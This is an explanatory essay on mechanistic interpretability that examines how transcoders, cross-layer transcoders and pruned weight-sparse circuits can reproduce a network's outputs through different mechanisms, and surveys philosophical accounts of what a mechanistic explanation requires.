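Transcoders developed from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from those same activations. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, admits underestimating how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder only has to describe what the activations contain, but a transcoder describes a computation, and it can get the right results by the wrong computation. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of results shared at a lab meeting.

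The layer in Olah's toy model has one copy of network A, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for each input number, so it returns the absolute value of each.

Each number in the training data is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovers the layer's own units almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a feature that contributes

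p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

This λ is the feature's own weight. The feature turns on for p and writes p to the output. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three coordinates also shifted so they stayed off for p. The layer has no unit that treats p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something the layer hasn't.

We can see why training favours this feature by setting λ to 1 and b to 2. On p, the sum p·x is 3, so the activation is 1 and the output is correct. The ordinary solution needs three active features to produce the same output, and the memorising feature does it alone. Nearby inputs reveal the difference:

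| First three inputs | Layer returns | Memorising feature alone returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Other features can account for the last row. The second row's error barely raises the average error, because random inputs rarely come close to p. If each number is non-zero 5% of the time, the first three are all non-zero in only one of every 8,000 random inputs.

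When the layer has memorised nothing, such a feature can form only if the training data contains a repeated input and the objective rewards sparse activations. Olah varied both and found that memorisation depended on their product. To measure memorisation, Olah computed the length, in the direction of p, of what a feature writes on p, then subtracted the largest of the first three coordinates of what it writes, counting negative results as 0. The memorising feature above writes (1, 1, 1) and scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while an ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 0. Olah describes the measure as crude.

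### Matching the slopes as well

As a possible remedy, Olah proposes adding a term to the transcoder's loss that compares Jacobians. The Jacobian of a layer at a given input is a table of slopes, in which row i and column j hold the rate at which output i changes with input j. The new term is

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F,

the sum of the squared differences between the two tables.

At p, the layer's slopes for the first three coordinates are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature, with λ = 1, has a slope of 1 everywhere, because raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs. The two tables of slopes differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the penalty is 6.

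Computing full Jacobians for a real model would be far too expensive. A layer with 2,560 inputs and as many outputs has more than six million slopes at each position in the text. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and uses

E_v[K · ‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖²],

which has the same value on average for a suitable constant K. In the example, the eight vectors whose three entries are 1 or −1 give squared differences of 12 twice and 4 six times. Their average is again 6, with K = 1.

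In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates of p remained slightly rotated. Olah doesn't claim the penalty is ideal. A transcoder can artificially reduce it by growing features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so the sparsity term hardly penalises them. A sparsity term closer to a plain count of active features helps. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a real network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small slopes for those other concepts, and Olah sees no reason for a transcoder to reproduce them.

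Olah's argument for the Jacobian is that mechanisms are in the weights, but weights can change without changing the mechanism, for example when neurons are reordered or rescaled. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over active neurons, of the product of each neuron's outgoing and incoming weights. Reordering and rescaling leave this sum unchanged, and comparing it across inputs shows which neurons are active together.

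The sum is still a property of the layer's input-output function. Two layers that agree on an open region (one that includes a small neighbourhood around each of its points) have equal Jacobians throughout that region, however differently they compute their outputs. The penalty therefore favours a closer match between the functions around each training input, regardless of how the layers are implemented. If two ReLU layers have the same output and Jacobian at a point, they also agree on every input reachable from that point in a straight line without any unit in either layer turning on or off.

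The remedy can still be useful. In a single ReLU layer, each neuron bends the function along its own boundary, so we can usually infer a good deal about the neurons from the function, unless several neurons share a boundary. A wrong account of one layer therefore tends to give wrong outputs somewhere, as the memorising feature does near p, and a stricter extensional test can detect the error.

Olah also gives a reason to think transcoders can't diverge very far from the original. When researchers replace every MLP with its own transcoder, each transcoder has to predict the true result of its step, using a single row of features. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every operation would probably be the same program. Transcoders likewise have to match the original's intermediate states between layers, which constrains the mechanism of the whole network and leaves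 them free to differ only within each layer. How much this limits divergence depends on whether each step has to use the result of the one before.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a variant in which it doesn't. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If a^k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the estimate for the MLP in layer ℓ is

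ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} · a^k.

Training reduces the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Anthropic trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for its Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

They adopted this design because similar features often appear in many successive layers and simply amplify one another. A feature that writes to all later layers can replace such a chain. In their graphs of how features influence one another, paths from input to output had an average length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

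When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. To study one prompt, they add back the transcoder's error at each layer and keep the attention patterns fixed, which makes the output match exactly. But this correction would produce an exact match even for a poor transcoder. They acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and compare it to approximating a curve near one point, since the approximation can diverge from the curve farther away.

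The researchers therefore perturbed features in both the original and replacement models. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the discrepancies grew considerably, especially in the size of the effects. In another test, they removed one feature and measured how much others changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from their graphs. Both tests are evidence about intensional dependence, which the training objective doesn't measure. They support using the graphs to form hypotheses about nearby steps, but give much less support to a long chain of steps.

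### Two steps become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the method on a Boolean toy model with a known circuit. The researchers set the model's weights by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

with inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
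g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

so either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. Under enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features did all the work, four of them responding to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced the outputs, but its second layer read e, f, g and h, as the model's does.

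One feature that could do such a job is

t = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3).

The feature t is 1 on (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. On that input the model has e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. The feature can write e and g through its decoder for layer one, and i through its decoder for layer two. All the intermediate states then match, but in the transcoder i no longer comes from e and g. If we set e to 0 between the layers, the model's i falls to 0, while the transcoder's i stays at 1 because t reads only the inputs. Olah's comparison with sorting doesn't help here, because a program could hold the right list after every operation and still compute each list from the original input.

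The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because one active feature replaces three. A shallow replacement may need many more features in total, but most are inactive on any given input, and the objective penalises only the active ones. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for an active feature is λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a), where a is the activation and W_dec joins the feature's decoders for all layers into one vector. If c, a and the length of each layer's decoder are all 1, two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2 · tanh(1) = 1.52, in units of λ. One feature that writes to both layers has a decoder of length √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89. Some versions of the penalty leave out the decoders, so writing to a second layer adds nothing to it.

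A reader of the study argued that a faithful single-layer transcoder should be possible for this task. Georg Lange, a co-author, replied that it can't be faithful because the real circuit has two separate steps, and that perfect reconstruction was never the purpose of the tool. The reconstruction in the toy model is perfect on the 16 training inputs, but not on all real-valued inputs. On (2, −1, 1, 1), for example, the model has e = 2 and i = 1, while t and the three features like it are all 0. A wider extensional test would therefore also reveal this shortcut, although researchers disagree about whether faithfulness means anything more than correct predictions on new inputs.

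The developers, Ameisen and colleagues, had already described this risk. In their example prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange. To the extent that the exchange also takes place in the underlying model, they say, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful. They defend it on the practical grounds that shorter graphs are easier to read and that a long chain can break if one of its features is missing.

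### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the study of cross-layer transcoders looked for indirect signs of skipped steps. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In cross-layer graphs of Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it accumulated steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

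The researchers also examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph contained features for words about selling and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed these features in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and similar changes occurred with an invented licence. They found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation.

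The intervention is good evidence that Gemma contains a direction with a general effect on verb forms, but it doesn't show how much of the original prediction passes through that direction. The researchers concede that the cross-layer account of this phrase could be right and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder, whose training is also extensional. They suggest testing this by breaking the link between layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely repeat one feature, and fail if a later layer depends on the earlier result.

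Their preferred change to training is to penalise each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would grow with N instead of √N. Another researcher had tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Restricting each feature to a few nearby layers would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow shorter ones.

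Per-layer transcoders can also fail to match the Jacobian of the MLP they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied Olah's comparison of Jacobians to transcoders for language models, with a score of 1 for Jacobians that match apart from their overall size and 0 for unrelated ones. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian scored only about 0.3 against the MLP's. What they call neuron features, whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single MLP neuron, scored about the same on their own as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

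Part of the shortfall may be harmless if superposition blurs the Jacobian as Olah expects. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the training objective leaves many features undetermined. They trained two transcoders with a million features each, identical except for their random starting values, and only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. About half of those were neuron features. When they instead started the features at the MLP's neuron directions, training reached the same loss, but the share of features with input weights similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Two transcoders can thus do equally well on the objective while dividing the computation into very different parts, so the objective doesn't identify a single division.

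Output scores can conflict. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a trained linear correction. This reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than a transcoder did, but stayed closer to the original model's next-word predictions. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to matter little to the model's predictions. In cross-layer transcoders for two models, features that relied more on their later decoders tended to resemble neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary, and they compared slopes without testing how the models respond to larger interventions.

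Researchers can instead build circuits from the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders do. Using neurons avoids the error introduced by training a replacement for them, but researchers still have to choose which neurons to include.

### Circuits that pruning creates

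Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make that choice easier by training models that are simpler from the start. They worried that replacement models might reveal the structure of the chosen method along with that of the network. They trained transformers on Python code, keeping most of the weights at zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections.

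They tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it with all other nodes held at their average values. It stopped at a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At equal loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

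The pruned model is still a replacement optimised for its outputs, although no transcoder is involved. The search doesn't even require it to agree with the original network, because the loss depends on the right answer to the task. An outside researcher repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and confirmed that weight-sparse models had smaller circuits for two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. The researcher also found several ways a small, readable circuit can misrepresent the network it comes from.

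The first test used a nonsense task, in which the network had to complete phrases such as "when Leo went home," with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found circuits of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is mildly reassuring, but there was no reason for the network to learn the nonsense task. The search created that behaviour by choosing which nodes to freeze, rather than finding it in the network.

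Comparing activations before and after pruning showed that the mechanism had changed. In the original network for the pronoun task, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every word, but it still picked up the name's gender because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node that had been positive on male names became negative on female names. A third component distinguished questions from statements only after pruning, so it couldn't have done that job in the original.

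The next test used sentences with two people, in which the right pronoun refers to the first. The training examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The original network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have relied on the second method. The researcher repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had the wrong mechanism despite having the right outputs on the training examples. The mechanism a run found depended on its random starting point.

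The normalisation step that can mimic self-repair can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose 20 nodes each contribute 1 to the right answer and the network divides their total by 40. If pruning removes 18 of these nodes and the divisor falls to 4, the result is still 0.5. Fixing the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also improved their answers for same-gender pairs in a larger model, but made them worse in a smaller one.

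These results don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their averages, while the replication set them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes.

Gao and colleagues had also tested removing a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact network, which severely damaged its performance. This shows that the output depends intensionally on those nodes, but not that each node plays the same role in the full network as in the pruned one. They had better evidence for a circuit that counts how deeply brackets are nested. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full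 network did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is harder to explain as an artefact of pruning, because the search for the circuit never optimised for it.

Another researcher, who had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of graph, proposed removing only some of the nodes outside a circuit, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail. If the search succeeds by removing nodes whose effects happen to cancel, putting some of them back should reveal the cancellation. A subset chosen to make the circuit fail would have to be the same for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise the choice could exploit random noise and make even a faithful circuit fail.

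The flaw is in the search for circuits, and weight-sparse training may still be useful without that search. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, which wasn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train weight-sparse models as replacements for dense ones. They add translators between the two models at every layer, and train the pair so that a run can start in one model, continue in the other and still produce the dense model's predictions. Unlike a comparison of final outputs, this objective tests whether the dense model can use the replacement's intermediate states, but the computations between those states can still differ.

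## Which notion does a mechanistic explanation require?

Two models can pass through the same intermediate states and still compute those states differently. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to capture that difference. Some think the input-output function is enough for certain explanations. Others think an explanation must describe the network's actual parts, or its causal structure at a chosen level of detail. Still others say it depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers who seem to disagree about what an explanation is often have different hypothetical changes in mind.

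### What would have happened otherwise?

In a 2003 book, the philosopher James Woodward argued that to explain an outcome is to identify what makes a difference to it. In his view, a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different and shows how someone could change the outcome, at least in principle. Geiger and colleagues build their theory of computation on this account.

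Take again the two networks for the absolute value, A = h + g and B = 2h − l, where h is ReLU(x), g is ReLU(−x) and l is x. Both return 3 at x = 3, but several things could have been different:

| What if... | A would return | B would return |
|---|---|---|
| the input had been −5? | 5 | 5 |
| h had been 0? | 0 | −3 |
| the weight on h had been half as large? | 1.5 | 0 |

Someone who knows only that the networks compute |x| can answer the question in the first row but not the other two. Woodward's account doesn't determine which rows matter. Inputs and neurons are both variables that one can change, so an explanation that covers only the first row still identifies something that makes a difference to the output. We therefore have to decide which kind of change an explanation should cover before we can judge it.

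### When the function is enough

Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, but they note that some philosophers, including Rusanen and Lappi in 2016, explicitly deny this. The denial is easiest to understand for facts that follow from mathematics. For example, A returns the same number for 3 and −3 because it computes the absolute value, and |x| = |−x| for every number. This explanation also applies to B, while one that cites A's units doesn't explain why B does the same.

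The function can even explain why a mechanism fails. Suppose a single unit receives two binary inputs and returns 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than c. No choice of weights makes it compute XNOR. To return 1 on (0, 0), c must be negative. To return 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), w1 and w2 must each be at most c. Their sum is then at most 2c, which is less than c, so the unit returns 0 on (1, 1), where XNOR is 1. The function and the type of unit therefore explain why such a unit never learned the task, however long it was trained, and the particular weights it ended up with add nothing to the explanation.

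The philosopher Frances Egan explains a cognitive capacity by the mathematical function that a system computes. On this view, saying that a system computes |x| explains how it judges distances from zero, even if we don't yet know its parts. Chan and colleagues take a similar view of what needs explaining, since causal scrubbing treats functions with the same outputs on a dataset as the same behaviour. But their hypotheses also name intermediate steps, so they don't think the function is the whole explanation.

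These explanations assume that the system computes the function. If someone asks how A gets from −3 to 3, the answer "it computes the absolute value" only repeats what they already know. If the only evidence that a network computes |x| is a list of its outputs, the claim may be little more than a summary of that list.

### Explaining by parts

The second complaint is the main one that mechanist philosophers make. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or forms of organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational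 neuroscience*, uses the same standard to separate computational models that explain from those that only describe or predict accurately.

The best argument for this view is that a description can predict a network's outputs without explaining how the network produces them. A table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 predicts the answer of every network that has learned the task perfectly, but nobody could tell from the table whether a network adds angles or averages positions. Kaplan and Craver's standard also distinguishes A from B, because B's description gives all of A's outputs but overstates the effect of h.

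The standard doesn't specify what counts as an identifiable component or how much detail to include. Neurons are the obvious candidates for components, but a rotated direction across several neurons sometimes fits an algorithm when no single neuron does. On the question of detail, Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, says Kaplan and Craver think a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant details. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that one can always write down every step of a neural network's calculation on a given input. This record formally proves that the network returns a particular output for that input, but it's usually far too long to help anyone understand why. So a mechanist needs some way to decide which details are relevant.

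Some philosophers of neuroscience reject the standard itself. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta 2014) discusses the Gabor model, a formula for the patterns of light and dark to which cells in the visual cortex respond. The formula doesn't correspond to the cells' parts, so Kaplan would call it descriptive, not explanatory. Chirimuuta replies that the model answers important questions of Woodward's kind. Ross makes a related case for "minimal models", which explain why physically different systems behave alike, by showing that their differences don't matter.

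Chirimuuta and Kaplan can both be right, because the Gabor model is enough to answer some questions but not others. It predicts how the cell's response would change if the pattern changed, but predicting what would happen if a drug blocked some of the cell's inputs requires a model of the parts. The remaining disagreement is over whether the first kind of answer counts as an explanation, and Woodward's account gives no reason to deny that it does.

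### Matching the network layer by layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the mechanist standard to neural networks. They want explanations that follow a process from start to finish without gaps. For example, they would explain that a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average spacing between them. They prefer this to saying that the rod expands because all metals do when heated.

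They assume that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, made up of computations over the representations it has learned. An explanation has what they call explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches this ideal. To make this precise, they let x_i be the network's activations at layer i and s_i the activations that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is faithful over a set of data D to the extent that

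s_i closely matches x_i at every layer i, for inputs in D.

Explanatory faithfulness requires the stages of an explanation to match the network's layers, so that one can locate each stage in the network. Behavioural faithfulness requires only matching outputs. Two algorithms that agree on every output may therefore differ in explanatory faithfulness.

The definition is stricter than comparing outputs, but it compares activations only on ordinary runs. The cross-layer transcoder that merged two steps of a Boolean circuit into one would therefore count as perfectly faithful, because its states match the original's at both layers on all the training inputs. In effect, the definition treats each layer as another output to match. Later, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the explanation's causal structure must fit the network's at every stage, which would exclude the transcoder. That requirement is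 better, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

The formula is also too strict in some cases. If we add a layer to A that passes h and g on unchanged, a two-stage explanation no longer matches the network layer by layer, though few people would say that A now works differently. If we rescale a neuron, its activations may no longer be close to those in the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise part of this problem. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

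Their account of representation takes more from causal tests. Following earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, they say that activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information, so removing it harms performance.
- Misrepresentation: by copying activations from another input, one can make the network mistake the current input for one that has the property.

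The cancelling network y = x1 + p + q, where p carries x2 and q carries −x2, shows why the last condition is needed. At x1 = 4 and x2 = 7, the output is 4. The node p seems to meet the first two conditions, because it carries information about x2 and setting it to 0 changes the output to −3. But if we copy in p = 10 from a run with x2 = 10, the network returns 7, whereas it would return 4 on a real input with x1 = 4 and x2 = 10. To reproduce the effect of changing x2 to 10, we would have to change q to −10 as well.

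Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt the argument that science's success would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, so they probably contain representations that correspond to things in the world. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations when we intervene on them, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

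The second step works only if a wrong explanation would be unlikely to succeed. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps reached perfect scores even on untrained networks, so success with such maps is to be expected whether or not the explanation is right. Even when success is not so easily achieved, it doesn't rule out a rival explanation, since a description in terms of x1 and x2 can pass the same tests as one in terms of their sum and difference. The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately true, but not that it is the only such explanation.

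### Causal structure at a chosen level

Geiger and colleagues require less detail than this. Their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", is that a system implements a computation only if we can redescribe the system's variables, one-to-one, so that the computation is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed system. An explanation can then ignore some units and merge others, and its steps needn't line up with layers. But interventions on the variables it does name must have the effects it implies.

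The strongest reason for this view is that very different systems can run the same algorithm. Geiger and colleagues want to say that a child and a neural network both compare two pairs of objects by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements. Requiring the same parts would rule this out, and requiring only the same outputs would make it trivial.

They present the principle as a necessary condition but are inclined to accept it as sufficient too, because it provides the kind of control that Woodward's account requires. But if we can redescribe the variables without limit, nearly every network that solves the task would count as implementing nearly every algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this might be good news, since it means there is always some way to control a network through notions such as "same shape". However, the map constructed in the proof already contains the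 answers, so someone who used these controls would learn how to force an answer, but very little about how the network normally reaches one.

The controls may also be impossible to find in practice. Geiger and colleagues contrast Woodward, who requires only that a manipulation be possible in principle, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which they take to be about what people can actually do. They concede that if the necessary maps are hard to find, one might hesitate to call the results good causal explanations. This hesitation seems right if the aim is to use the explanation to change something. But a practical requirement is less helpful as a definition, because a network's mechanism shouldn't change when someone develops a better search method.

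Sun and Toneva approach the question by comparing explanations with each other. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. For a given architecture and set of permitted alignment maps, the implementations of an interpretation are all the settings of the network that it correctly abstracts. The distance between two interpretations is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, the Hausdorff distance between {0, 1} and {0, 5} is 4, because 5 is the number farthest from the other set, and the nearest member of that set is 1.

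They also measure how much an interpretation leaves out, using the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. If the interpretation is the network's full circuit and only one map is allowed, it has a single implementation and leaves out nothing. At the other extreme, the interpretation "the input determines the output in one step" fits every network that solves the task. For the absolute value, it fits both A and B. The interpretation "add the positive part of x to the positive part of −x" fits A, and whether it also fits B depends on whether a map may compute h − l.

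Why not define an algorithm without mentioning any level of detail? Sun and Toneva prove that this fails, because any two networks with the same outputs would then count as running the same algorithm. Their theorem has three parts, which we can apply to A and B:

1. Both networks have the same one-step description, so there is a level at which they are identical.
2. A larger network could run A and B side by side and return the average of their results. Both would then be abstractions of this one network.
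3. If each network also has a spare variable that affects nothing, there is a one-to-one translation between them. It stores all of one network's other hidden values in the other's spare variable, which is possible because a single real number can encode a whole list of them.

The first part shows that it isn't enough to ask whether two networks match at some level. The second part is weaker than it looks, because its proof permits interventions only on the input and output. If we instead set A's copy of h to 0 in the combined network at x = 3, the final output is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, but A's description implies 0. The third part depends on translations as permissive as those in the proof about alignment maps. So the theorem supports separate restrictions on the level of description and on the maps.

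Sun and Toneva's theory is intensional about networks, but even with both restrictions, its criterion is extensional about explanations. It identifies an interpretation with the set of networks that fit it, much as mathematicians identify a function with its set of input-output pairs. Two descriptions that fit exactly the same networks therefore count as one interpretation, even if people find one much easier to understand. That may be acceptable, but the theory also doesn't determine which level to choose.

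### Three uses of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals, interests and limitations of the people who use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, although they set a stricter standard for faithfulness. They think that people who want to make crude interventions, people who want guarantees about a model's performance, and people who are simply curious may need different amounts of detail. We can make this more exact by asking which dependences each use requires.

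The least demanding use of an explanation is to predict outputs on familiar inputs. This requires only the function on those inputs, so a list of past results is enough. A, B and a network that copies x are interchangeable for someone who will only enter positive numbers.

Predicting outputs on new inputs is harder, because nobody has observed the function there. Knowing the mechanism can help, but a description that passes every causal test on familiar inputs may still give wrong predictions. Suppose we have tested A only on positive numbers, where g is always 0. We might conclude that the network passes on the positive part of x and does nothing else. This description gives the right output on every positive input and passes every interchange intervention between such inputs. For instance, if we copy h from a run on 5 into a run on 2, both the network and the description return 5. But at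 x = −3 the description gives 0, and A returns 3. The tests could not reveal what g does when it is active, though we could see this immediately from the weights. To predict outputs on new inputs, we need to know how the parts respond to states that the tests never produced.

Yet the prediction is about the function. Someone who believed that A worked like B would be wrong about the mechanism but would still predict A's output correctly for every real number. For prediction, facts about the mechanism are evidence about the function, and a mistake about the mechanism is harmless if it leads to the right function.

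However, we can't predict the effect of deleting h without knowing how each network uses it. After the deletion, A becomes ReLU(−x) and B becomes −x, which agree on negative inputs but not on positive ones.

Further training is also a form of editing, and it can make the two networks' outputs differ without anyone choosing a unit to change. Suppose we train only the weights in the final sum, which are 1 and 1 in A and 2 and −1 in B. We take one step of gradient descent on the input 3, with a target of 0, squared error and a step size of 1/36. In A, the slope of the error is 18 for the weight on h and 0 for the weight on g, so the weights become 0.5 and 1. In B, the slope is 18 for both weights, so they become 1.5 and −1.5.

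| | A returns | B returns |
|---|---|---|
| At x = 3, before training | 3 | 3 |
| At x = 3, after training | 1.5 | 0 |
| At x = −3, before training | 3 | 3 |
| At x = −3, after training | 3 | 4.5 |

Both networks started with the same function and were trained on the same example, but they now disagree even on an input that wasn't part of the training. Geiger and colleagues argue more generally that to explain how a system will adapt to new tasks, we usually have to consider how it learns. A description of the function alone isn't enough for this, and neither is a description of the mechanism that leaves out which weights the training will change.

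The three uses therefore need different facts:

| Use | Facts required | Does it matter whether the network is A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict outputs on familiar inputs | The function on those inputs | No |
| Predict outputs on new inputs | The function on the new inputs, which the mechanism may help to infer | No |
| Predict the effects of editing | How the output depends on the parts that the edit changes | Yes |

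An engineer doesn't need a complete account of the mechanism for every edit. If the engineer plans to change only g, A's dependence on h hardly matters. An explanation that is right about small changes can be wrong about large ones, so the engineer should say how large a change the explanation has to cover.

### Does mechanism matter only for generalisation?

Most people who study a network's mechanism hope to predict what it will do in new situations. Geiger and colleagues think that, for this purpose, an account of implementation needs more than causal abstraction. They imagine a child who can tell whether two pairs of objects are alike when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child does this by judging each pair as same or different and then comparing the judgements, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If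 the child failed, we would conclude that the internal state we had taken to mean "same" meant something narrower.

This helps explain why the two circuits for comparing pairs seem different, although each translates into the other and they agree on every input they were built for. The circuit with gate B2 would be easier to extend to a new kind of object, because it only needs a new component to pass the right judgement to that gate. The circuit with node D2 never uses a separate judgement of the second pair, so it has no single place to add the new judgement.

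Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language models by Huang and others, in which causal variables found using only linear maps helped predict how the models would behave on variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had. This suggests that some internal variables are useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that a correct mechanism is always necessary or that linear maps will always find it.

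In a discussion of the study of cross-layer transcoders, one reader said that faithfulness is really about generalisation to inputs outside the training distribution, and asked the researchers to test their toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers liked the test but disagreed with the definition. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so they would agree on every input but work differently. The reader declined to argue about definitions, but cared about unfaithfulness only when it led to wrong predictions about new inputs.

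The example is a good objection to the definition. To multiply 6 by 14, one model uses repeated addition, passing through 14, 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84. The other uses the school method, computing 6 × 4 = 24 and 6 × 10 = 60, then adding them. If faithfulness depended only on outputs, it would be equally right to describe either model as using either method. But someone who looked for the number 60 inside the first model would not find it.

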